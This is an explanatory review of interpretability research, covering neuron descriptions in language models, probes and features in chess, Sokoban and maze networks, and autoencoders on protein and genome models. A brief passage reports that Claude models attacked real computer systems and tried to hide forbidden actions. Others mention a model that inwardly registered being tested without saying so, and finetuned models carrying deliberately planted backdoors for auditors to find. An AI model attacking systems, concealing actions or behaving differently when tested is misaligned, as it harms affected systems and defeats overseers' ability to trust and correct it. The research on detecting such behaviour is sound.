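An imaginative analyst can find a connection between almost any two inputs, so a description of a neuron needs to predict something new. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to meet that standard in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a follow-up from Goodfire, co-authored by Cammarata, on the open language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, which means that in each layer a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of many blocks of neurons.

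They first checked whether weak activations matter. For every token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the selected blocks and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. A description that covers only the strong activations could therefore still account for most of a neuron's influence.

They then traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped these patterns into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed the others', and the rest had a few. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are fully polysemantic.

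For the prediction tests, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Using the description, another language model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. New text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

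The 95% figure is the least impressive of these. If a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for every real firing. It is harder to write a record-breaking passage from a vague description. The 73% figure is for one neuron at a time, so it doesn't show how well the model would run if descriptions replaced all its neurons together.

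Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons before Goodfire did. Their January 2026 paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons describe a language model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and it traced circuits directly among neurons. This result weakens one of the main reasons for using autoencoders despite their drawbacks.

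### What a neuron writes

Most attempts to describe neurons look at the inputs that activate them. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did this for all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a language model whose descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at neurons' outputs instead. A neuron in a transformer adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Different inputs can only change how much of that vector the neuron adds, or reverse the vector by making the activation negative.

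One neuron in the Llama model becomes active and adds "John" in two prompts that look unrelated, one about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description of the neuron doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives its definition:

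J = average of ∂(final vector at this or a later position) / ∂(residual stream at the chosen layer)

The derivative measures how much a small change to the residual stream at one layer changes the final vector, from which the model computes its output. J is this derivative averaged over many prompts and positions. Multiplying a neuron's vector by J estimates the neuron's effect on that final vector, and the model's output weights convert the result into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens indicate what the neuron generally makes the model more likely to write. This reading is approximate because it assumes that the layers in between respond in proportion to the change.

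In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so an analyst doesn't need a new translation for each layer. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

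Deleting the John neuron to change what the model writes about the Gospel could also change what it writes about the password tool. An engineer who had read the neuron's output vector could see that risk in advance, but the automated description would not have revealed it.

### How much of the model do readable neurons explain?

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss and counting how many neurons it had to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would take 33 days without a break to read the neurons behind one token. The number also rose with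 size in the three other families of ordinary, single-block models, with increases ranging from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3.

The same post questions how much of the apparent selectivity of neurons in mixture-of-experts models comes from the neurons themselves. A router sends similar tokens to the same block, so a neuron there may look selective only because it never receives anything else. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. The post doesn't extend this conclusion to Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token itself, but it notes that Goodfire left untouched the one block that processes every token. With that block included, the model needs 12% of its active neurons to stay within the 2.9%.

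Even 2.9% may be more harmful than it sounds. Bushnaq warned that, with autoencoders, a small rise in loss can hide a large drop in ability, especially in a model whose loss is already low. The same warning applies to deleting neurons.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises another doubt by asking which prompts and documents Goodfire drew its conclusions from. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, and a description that works on ordinary prose may fail in those cases. testingthewaters suggests trying gibberish, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt alone. The post also proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

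*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that several established researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

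Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be true. Someone could know the main function of 90% of neurons and still be unable to explain why 286,000 of them together produced a particular word. No outsider has checked the 90% figure yet, though inneratom-ai plans to. Goodfire also has a financial stake in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took particular interest in Cammarata's work.

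### Specialised models, adapted or trained from scratch

Many specialised models are made by finetuning an existing general language model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of several finetuned models with the same neuron in the original. Researchers had deliberately trained flaws into the finetuned models, such as a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue. The comparison showed that finetuning reuses functions that neurons had acquired in the original training. It also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

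Such reuse would save the owner of a finetuned model a lot of work. If the original model is popular, descriptions of its neurons may already exist, and the owner can begin with the neurons that changed most. Readable neurons also have other uses. Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons for harmful text and found that they generally detected it better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Most of the methods the researchers tested for removing knowledge seemed to hide it instead.

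Narrow finetuning leaves a trace that is even easier to read. An analyst runs the original and finetuned models on the same random text, unrelated to the finetuning, and subtracts one model's activations at the first few tokens from the other's. When the analyst adds this difference to the model's activations, the model writes text that resembles the finetuning data in format and general content. For example, a model finetuned on hospital discharge letters might produce something like discharge letters. An auditor can tell from this what the training was about, but not which rule the model learned.

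There is less neuron-level evidence for networks trained from scratch on one task. Cammarata's improved version of InceptionV1 is the best sign in this debate that such networks can be readable. But InceptionV1 is a favourable case because it sorts photographs into categories that people chose and named, so features such as "car" and "dog" are both useful to the network and familiar to the analyst. The arithmetic networks are favourable cases too, yet those that multiply modulo a prime looked messy until someone put the numbers in the right order. This supports Cammarata's view that some of the mess comes from the tools. It also suggests how hard the search for the right order could be in a model of proteins or a game, where nobody knows it in advance.

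None of the 2026 tests of neurons described here covers a game-playing policy, a protein model or a medical risk score. The automated methods may also work poorly on such models, because they depend on a language model to describe what a neuron detects. If the neuron tracks one of the AlphaZero concepts that have no name, there may be no short description of it. Small specialised models do have the advantage that an analyst can examine every neuron in a network of a few hundred.

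### Anthropic's change of course

While some researchers were returning to neurons, Anthropic's main interpretability team was moving away from its old goal of decomposing networks completely into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that over the past year the team had turned mostly to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

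Lindsey gives practical reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what the model is doing. The team therefore wants tools that inspect activations directly. Claude models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to investigate why. These reasons are about urgency and aren't evidence that full decomposition is impossible. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

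*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer tools, which translates activations into sentences. The researchers train one copy of the language model they want to study to describe an activation in words, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the descriptions may not be faithful, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

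In its present form, this method can't be used on most of the models in this field that aren't language models, because both copies must already be able to handle text. A network that predicts how proteins fold or lands a spacecraft can't write a sentence about its own activations, so its analysts still have to work with neurons, probes and dictionaries.

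## What has been found inside game-playing networks?

Researchers have studied game-playing networks more than any other kind of specialised model. Games have exact rules, so an analyst can calculate what is true of a position and compare it with the network's activations. Chess also has centuries of written theory, which gives analysts concepts to look for in the network.

DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win, and the search uses these outputs to explore continuations. Because AlphaZero taught itself chess, any human concept inside it must come from the game, not from human examples.

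### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to look for such concepts. They ran positions from 100,000 human games through the network and recorded the 16,384 activations after each of its 20 blocks of layers, at many stages of training. Each concept was a quantity that a program can calculate from a position. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written scores for things like king safety. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has a fork or a pin.

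For each concept they trained a linear probe, with a penalty that limited how many activations it could use. They scored the probes for numerical concepts by

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation passed 0.75 after ten blocks, once training had reached 64,000 of its million steps. Many concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results.

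Some concepts were easiest to read in the network's early layers. Later layers may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Other concepts never became readable, and a disproportionate number of these concerned pawns. This may be partly because each probe could use only a few activations, which makes it bad at reading information spread across the board.

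In 12 cases of extreme error, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and White could take Black's queen in all of them. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for captures in progress. Stockfish's evaluation of a single position doesn't need to, because its search follows exchanges to their end.

McGrath and colleagues did not run causal tests, and they warn that a probe may detect something that only correlates with a concept. It is difficult to change one concept in a position without changing others. For example, moving a threatened queen to safety puts its own king in check if the queen was shielding it. A probe can also show where the network holds information about a concept, such as a mating threat, but not how the network calculated it.

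Low probe accuracy is just as hard to interpret. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess transformer with 270 million weights. Their probes for concepts such as control of the centre reached 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The researchers describe this drop as a drift toward alien representations, but the deeper layers may instead keep the concept in a form that the probe misses.

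OthelloGPT is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves alone. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts that early work suggested the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Later researchers labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, and linear probes using those labels read the board with over 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth layer onwards. Part of the difficulty came from the analysts' choice of description, as it did with the networks that multiply modulo a prime.

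### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people lack. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, the search provides the line of play AlphaZero prefers and some inferior lines. The researchers looked for a direction v among the activations such that

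v · (activations in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations in the inferior line)

at every step. Among the directions that fit, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries, which favours directions that involve few activations. Suppose there are only two activations, with values (2, 1) and then (3, 1) in the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) in the inferior one. The direction (1, 0) fits because the first activation is higher in the preferred line at both steps. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step.

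Many of these directions were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the directions. They then checked whether each remaining direction could be rebuilt more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This novelty test removed 27.1% of those left.

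Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
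|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. With about four puzzles per concept in each phase, a few easier puzzles could account for some of the gain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think this less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped to show whether the players had learned the concepts or were just looking for stranger moves.

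In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to make a queen sacrifice a few moves later that would otherwise lose.

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with another puzzle for the same concept. A player can still learn from examples to find such moves, even though no one can define the concept. An engineer who wanted to alter the concept would have a direction in the activations but no reliable description of what that direction does.

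### Does Leela look ahead?

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Its network plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess without search. It might do this by applying a vast number of rules of thumb to the current position, or by working out future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the network works out future moves in some difficult positions.

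The version of Leela they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a residual stream for each of the 64 squares, and its score for a move depends only on the final vectors of the squares where the move starts and ends. The researchers guessed that information about future moves would also be stored in the vectors for those moves' squares. They started with 900,000 puzzles, removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela got wrong, and kept 22,500.

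In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The square h4 isn't involved in the first move, so it should matter little to a network that relies only on rules of thumb. To test whether Leela uses squares like this, the team made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time.

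Patching the square where the third move lands, h4 in this example, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the changed square and the two where White's moves land averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

They also traced part of the route this information takes. Each layer divides attention among several units called heads, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 is equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also predict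 the best third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

These results show that Leela can look ahead, but not how often it does. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead, keeping only 2.5% of the original collection. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, compared with 47% of the full collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

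Follow-up work found more look-ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles to see whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but is then overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general preferences among moves, override the look-ahead, so someone who understood the look-ahead circuit perfectly could still predict the wrong move.

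### Tracing one position through the whole network

Other researchers have catalogued features in chess networks instead of testing for one algorithm. *Chessformer* (2026) found many features matching forks and pins in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. These features were most active on the squares involved. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites a study of a single Maia-3 attention head that suppresses aimless knight moves.

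In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow a decision through every layer of a newer Leela network. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input, and a similar tool for attention. Each tool had 16,384 features per layer, of which 30 could be active on any square.

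Three chess players rated how consistently features responded, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. The low score for neurons suggests that the readable neurons reported in language models may not turn up everywhere, though the players did not test descriptions by prediction as Goodfire did. Automatic labelling worked poorly because language models could not reliably interpret the features, even when given the board and the active squares.

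The researchers therefore wrote rules by hand for a selection of features and checked how well each feature matched its rule. A feature for the opponent's knights matched perfectly. Another feature was described as a check that loses a rook or queen. Its rule held on 71.5% of the squares where the feature was active, but the feature was active on only 11.6% of the squares where the rule held, so it picks out something narrower than its description.

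Their main example is a position where White can give mate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network normally solves 99.6% of such puzzles, but here it gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues changed features and watched the probability of the mating move:

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
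| Stop three features from carrying the supporting bishop's influence to h7 | 23.4% |
| Make a rook appear to defend h7 | 9.3% |
| Take White's pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |
| Remove the feature that detects the pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The second and third changes have the effects a chess player would expect. The influence of the g2 pawn is strange, because the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn leads the network to give too much weight to defence. Removing the pawn feature weakened a feature linked to exchanging queens and shifted another that tracks threats from the enemy rook.

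The researchers found the cause of the mistake, and their tests support these links, but the links explain only a small part of how that cause leads to the move. Removing the pawn feature had raised the mating move's probability by about 62 percentage points. Directly suppressing the queen-exchange feature raised it by only 3.6 points, and moving the rook-threat feature lowered the probability of the preferred pawn capture by 3.2 points.

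The intervention would also be a poor permanent repair, because the same feature detects the player's own pawns all over the board. Deleting it from the network would fix play in this position but probably worsen it in many others.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained on this game by trial and error. "Model-free" means nobody gave the network a simulator or rules for predicting what its actions would do.

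Bush and colleagues trained probes for concepts useful in planning, watched plans form in the activations, and then altered the plans to check that the network's actions changed accordingly. The last step provides the causal evidence missing from the AlphaZero probes. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the network's ability to do better when given extra computing time before a move. The planning resembled a search that runs forwards and backwards at once, with many parts in parallel.

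In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plans of a Sokoban-playing convolutional recurrent network to the weights that create them. The network stores information in channels, which are grids with one activation per square of the level. It repeatedly updates these grids using kernels, small sets of weights that combine each square with its neighbours in the same way everywhere. Some channels represent directions. A high activation at a square in the "right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right.

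In a simplified example of how this becomes a plan, a box stands on square 1 of a five-square corridor, and its goal is square 5. The "right" channel becomes active at square 1, and the kernel extends the activation to squares 2 and 3, because a box pushed right moves one square further along. Another kernel works backwards from the goal, activating square 4 and then square 3, where the two halves of the plan meet.

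If square 4 is a wall, the channel takes a negative value there. The kernels carry that value backwards and erase the activations at squares 3 and 2. A different channel, such as "down" at square 2, can then replace it, so the network in effect backtracks. The kernels thus contain part of a model of how pushes move boxes, although the network was never given one in training.

This is closer to an algorithm than anything found in the chess networks, because it explains how the weights turn one set of activations into the next. But Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered.

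### Redirecting a maze solver and a robot

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network that moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese, which in training was always near the top-right corner. The researchers ran the network on a maze with the cheese and then on the same maze without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" from the network's activations as it ran, the mouse behaved as if the cheese weren't there.

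The researchers could also change the mouse's goal. A convolutional network stores information square by square, so if a few activations that track the cheese are edited to indicate a different square, the mouse may go there instead. Another vector drew the mouse more strongly toward the top-right corner. The researchers calculated it by subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the same maze with a path opened to the corner.

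A cheese vector calculated in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. The vector therefore represents something like "cheese here" rather than a general desire for cheese that an engineer could turn down everywhere. The top-right vector often worked in other mazes, probably because the corner stays in the same place.

Steering has since spread to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) translated neurons' output vectors into the model's vocabulary, much as Shone and Dunlap later did for a language model. They grouped neurons with related meanings, such as speed or direction, and activated them to change the movements of a simulated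 robot and a physical arm. *RoboIRS* (2026) instead trains a classifier on a policy's activations and adds the classifier's weights to the residual stream as a steering vector. These methods have an advantage over work on chess networks because many robot policies start from language models and keep their vocabulary.

Knowing what a robot policy has recognised may not explain its mistakes. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes showed that a failing policy's grounding, the link between the instruction and the scene, was over 99% readable. The fault was in the later part that produces actions. Similarly, *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) notes that activations in Go networks can predict which technical terms human commentators will use, but that this doesn't mean a model applies those ideas when it chooses a move.

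### A small model that stayed opaque

The clearest failure concerns CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin and earns a reward of 10 for reaching it. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the reward from successive frames. The networks had low error on test frames, so one might expect them to contain features for the character, the coin and contact between the two.

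Filan used several standard tools to look for these features. With one, Filan adjusted a frame's pixels step by step to raise the predicted reward, hoping a recognisable coin or character would emerge. In a run that started from a real high-reward frame, the prediction rose to 50 after 8 steps, 229 after 64 and 1,401 after 128. At first the area around the character and coin became fuzzy, and by the end random-looking pixels covered nearly the whole frame.

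He also edited frames by hand, moving the character and coin, removing one of them, replacing the coin with an enemy, or painting the background in the coin's colours. The networks handled some edits well, and still predicted 9.8 for one frame with the character and coin moved left. But overall they badly mispredicted rewards in unfamiliar situations, and probes indicated that they didn't represent the relevant features adequately.

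The tools revealed a problem that the low test error had hidden, but they didn't clearly show what the networks were computing. An engineer would know not to trust such a model outside its training conditions, but not which weights to change. The networks were far less capable than Leela, so a model's skill doesn't reliably predict how easy it will be to interpret.

### How much of the play do these accounts explain?

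For chess, the published figures describe activations or selected positions, and can't be converted into a share of the network's moves. Lin and colleagues' replacement layers each capture more than 60% of the variance in the output they imitate. This is weak evidence about moves, because errors can build up from layer to layer, as they can with sparse autoencoders. Some of the features also remain unreadable. The look-ahead connection in layer 12 has a large effect in about a tenth of the puzzles tested, but those puzzles were chosen to show look-ahead, so the fraction can't be assumed to hold for ordinary games.

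Most of this work also leaves out the search that AlphaZero and Leela use in real games. A full account of a Leela game would have to explain how the search uses the network's output and when it leads to a different move than the network alone would produce.

A stricter test would be to write down the proposed algorithm, use it to choose moves in positions that weren't used to discover it, and count how often those moves match the network's. The Sokoban account is the best candidate because it specifies how a plan grows and when it gets erased. The AlphaZero probes couldn't be tested this way, because a list of the concepts present in a position doesn't determine a move.

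## How are readings checked in models of proteins, genomes and other scientific data?

Biologists have no exact rules, like those of chess, for determining what is true of a protein or a stretch of DNA. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. They usually know what a stretch of the string does only if someone has studied it, or a close relative, in an experiment, and their records have large gaps. Many proteins work through motifs, short patterns that recur in proteins with the same function, but the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database held only about 350 motifs as of 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*.

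Labelling features is harder too. People can often see what the sentences that activate a language model's feature have in common, but even experts struggle to read the strings of A, C, G and T that activate a genome model's feature, as Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* points out. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibodies, still relied heavily on experts to work out by hand what each feature meant. If a feature matches nothing on record, it could be an artefact, a known pattern that curators haven't entered yet, or something biologists haven't discovered.

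### Matching features to a database

Protein language models learn by predicting amino acids hidden from them. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small model, ESM-2-8M, which has six layers of 320 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders to turn each layer's activations into 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, from curated annotations in the Swiss-Prot protein database.

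A feature matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall inside the annotated regions. Recall is the share of the annotation that the feature finds, and it depends heavily on whether one counts amino acids or whole regions. One feature fires on just two positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes whose annotated region is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1, but its recall per amino acid is 0.011, so its F1 is 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a region as found if the feature fired anywhere inside it, which raises both recall and F1 to 1. This avoids penalizing narrow features, but a match then doesn't show that the feature covers the whole concept.

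In the best layer, 2,548 features, about a quarter of the dictionary, matched a concept. The matches covered up to 143 of the 433 concepts. Across the layers, more than 80% of features matched no concept from the database.

Individual neurons did worse, with at most 46 in a layer matching a total of 15 concepts. A layer has only 320 neurons, so at most 14% of neurons matched, compared with 25% of features. That is a much smaller gap than the one between 46 and 2,548, which Simon and Zou call strong evidence of superposition. The rise from 15 concepts to 143 is more impressive, although the dictionary is 32 times as large and so has proportionally more chances to match.

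In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to Boltz-2, a model that predicts how proteins fold and how tightly other molecules bind to them. Boltz-2 keeps a vector for every position and every pair of positions. A complex with 500 positions has 250,000 pairs, which makes an ordinary autoencoder unwieldy. The researchers therefore compressed the pair information into a short summary for each position and trained one set of features to rebuild both kinds of vector.

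In the better of two layers, the autoencoder's features matched 29.1% of the concepts when recall was calculated over single positions and 53.2% when it was calculated over whole complexes, so changing the scoring rule alone nearly doubled the result. Neurons from a larger version of ESM-2 matched 0.8% and 19.7%, respectively. Because those neurons belong to a different model, the comparison doesn't show how much the autoencoder improved on Boltz-2's own neurons.

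Migliorini and colleagues also looked for the features behind Boltz-2's estimates of binding strength. A weighted sum of 291 features, out of 16,384, accounted for 53% of the variance in those estimates. Most of the ten most influential features in each layer responded to the ligand, the small molecule that binds to the protein. A drug designer would probably want to understand these features most, but the researchers couldn't say what they stood for because annotations for ligands are scarce.

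### Features without a match

A feature that has no database match can still have a useful description. For each of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated the feature to different degrees. Claude described the feature and used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate it. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. This is encouraging, but Claude also saw database information about the new proteins, so it could sometimes have succeeded by recognising a protein's family without knowing which part of the protein the feature detects.

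Some apparent errors were gaps in the database. One feature fires on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a known motif. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix annotation, and a second database, InterPro, lists the motif for the remaining protein too. Another feature suggested binding sites in bacterial enzymes, but no database entry was available to confirm or refute them, so they remain predictions.

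In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025), Adams, Bai and colleagues looked for features that help predict measurable properties of proteins, such as melting temperature or location in the cell. They trained autoencoders on a version of ESM-2 with 650 million weights, then trained linear probes to predict these properties from the resulting features. A probe can seem to generalise if its training data include a close evolutionary relative of a test protein. For melting temperature, the researchers therefore grouped sequences that were at least 25% identical and put each whole group in either the training or the test data.

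The probes did about as well with autoencoder features as with the original activations, and the features with the largest weights often matched known biology. For proteins in the cell nucleus, the top features detected nuclear localisation signals, which direct a protein to the nucleus. Other features were only proxies for the property being predicted. In an early layer, for example, the main feature for predicting a helix detected proline, an amino acid often found at a helix's ends. The melting-temperature probes relied mostly on simple counts of amino acids.

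One feature that helped predict whether a protein sits in a membrane activates mainly on long runs of the amino acid alanine, and nobody knows why these should matter. Adams and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, which are a bias in the training data, a fault in the autoencoder or in ESM-2, and an undiscovered mechanism. Better prediction on held-out proteins couldn't distinguish a data bias from an undiscovered mechanism, because a bias throughout the database would improve those predictions too.

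### A virus detector in a genome model

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduces a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. The Arc Institute, which led its development, and Goodfire trained an autoencoder on one of the model's later layers and found features for genes, the shapes of the proteins they encode, and RNA molecules. In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, features from Evo 2 were more interpretable than its raw activations in 42 of 55 tests on human genomic concepts.

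Feature 19746 fires on prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It also fires on the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. When the developers scrambled the letters of these snippets, the feature still fired, so it can't simply be matching viral sequences that Evo 2 has memorised.

*LAMBDA*, a benchmark from a separate group (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026), tested this feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The feature scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples and about 0.79 for the best conventional tool. A score of 0.636 is good for a single feature that nobody trained to find viruses. But the feature marked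 prophages cleanly in some genomes and was noisy or fired in the wrong places in others, which a few attractive examples wouldn't have revealed.

The same benchmark gives an idea of how often a disagreement with the database is a discovery. Lindsey and colleagues scanned the genomes with many models and found 305 regions that at least two models marked as viral but the reference data did not. They reviewed these regions by hand and judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had weak evidence, were unlikely to be viral, or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. Simon and Zou's missing annotations were real finds, but they were chosen examples, so a biologist who followed up every unmatched activation should expect a lower success rate.

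### Does the model use the feature?

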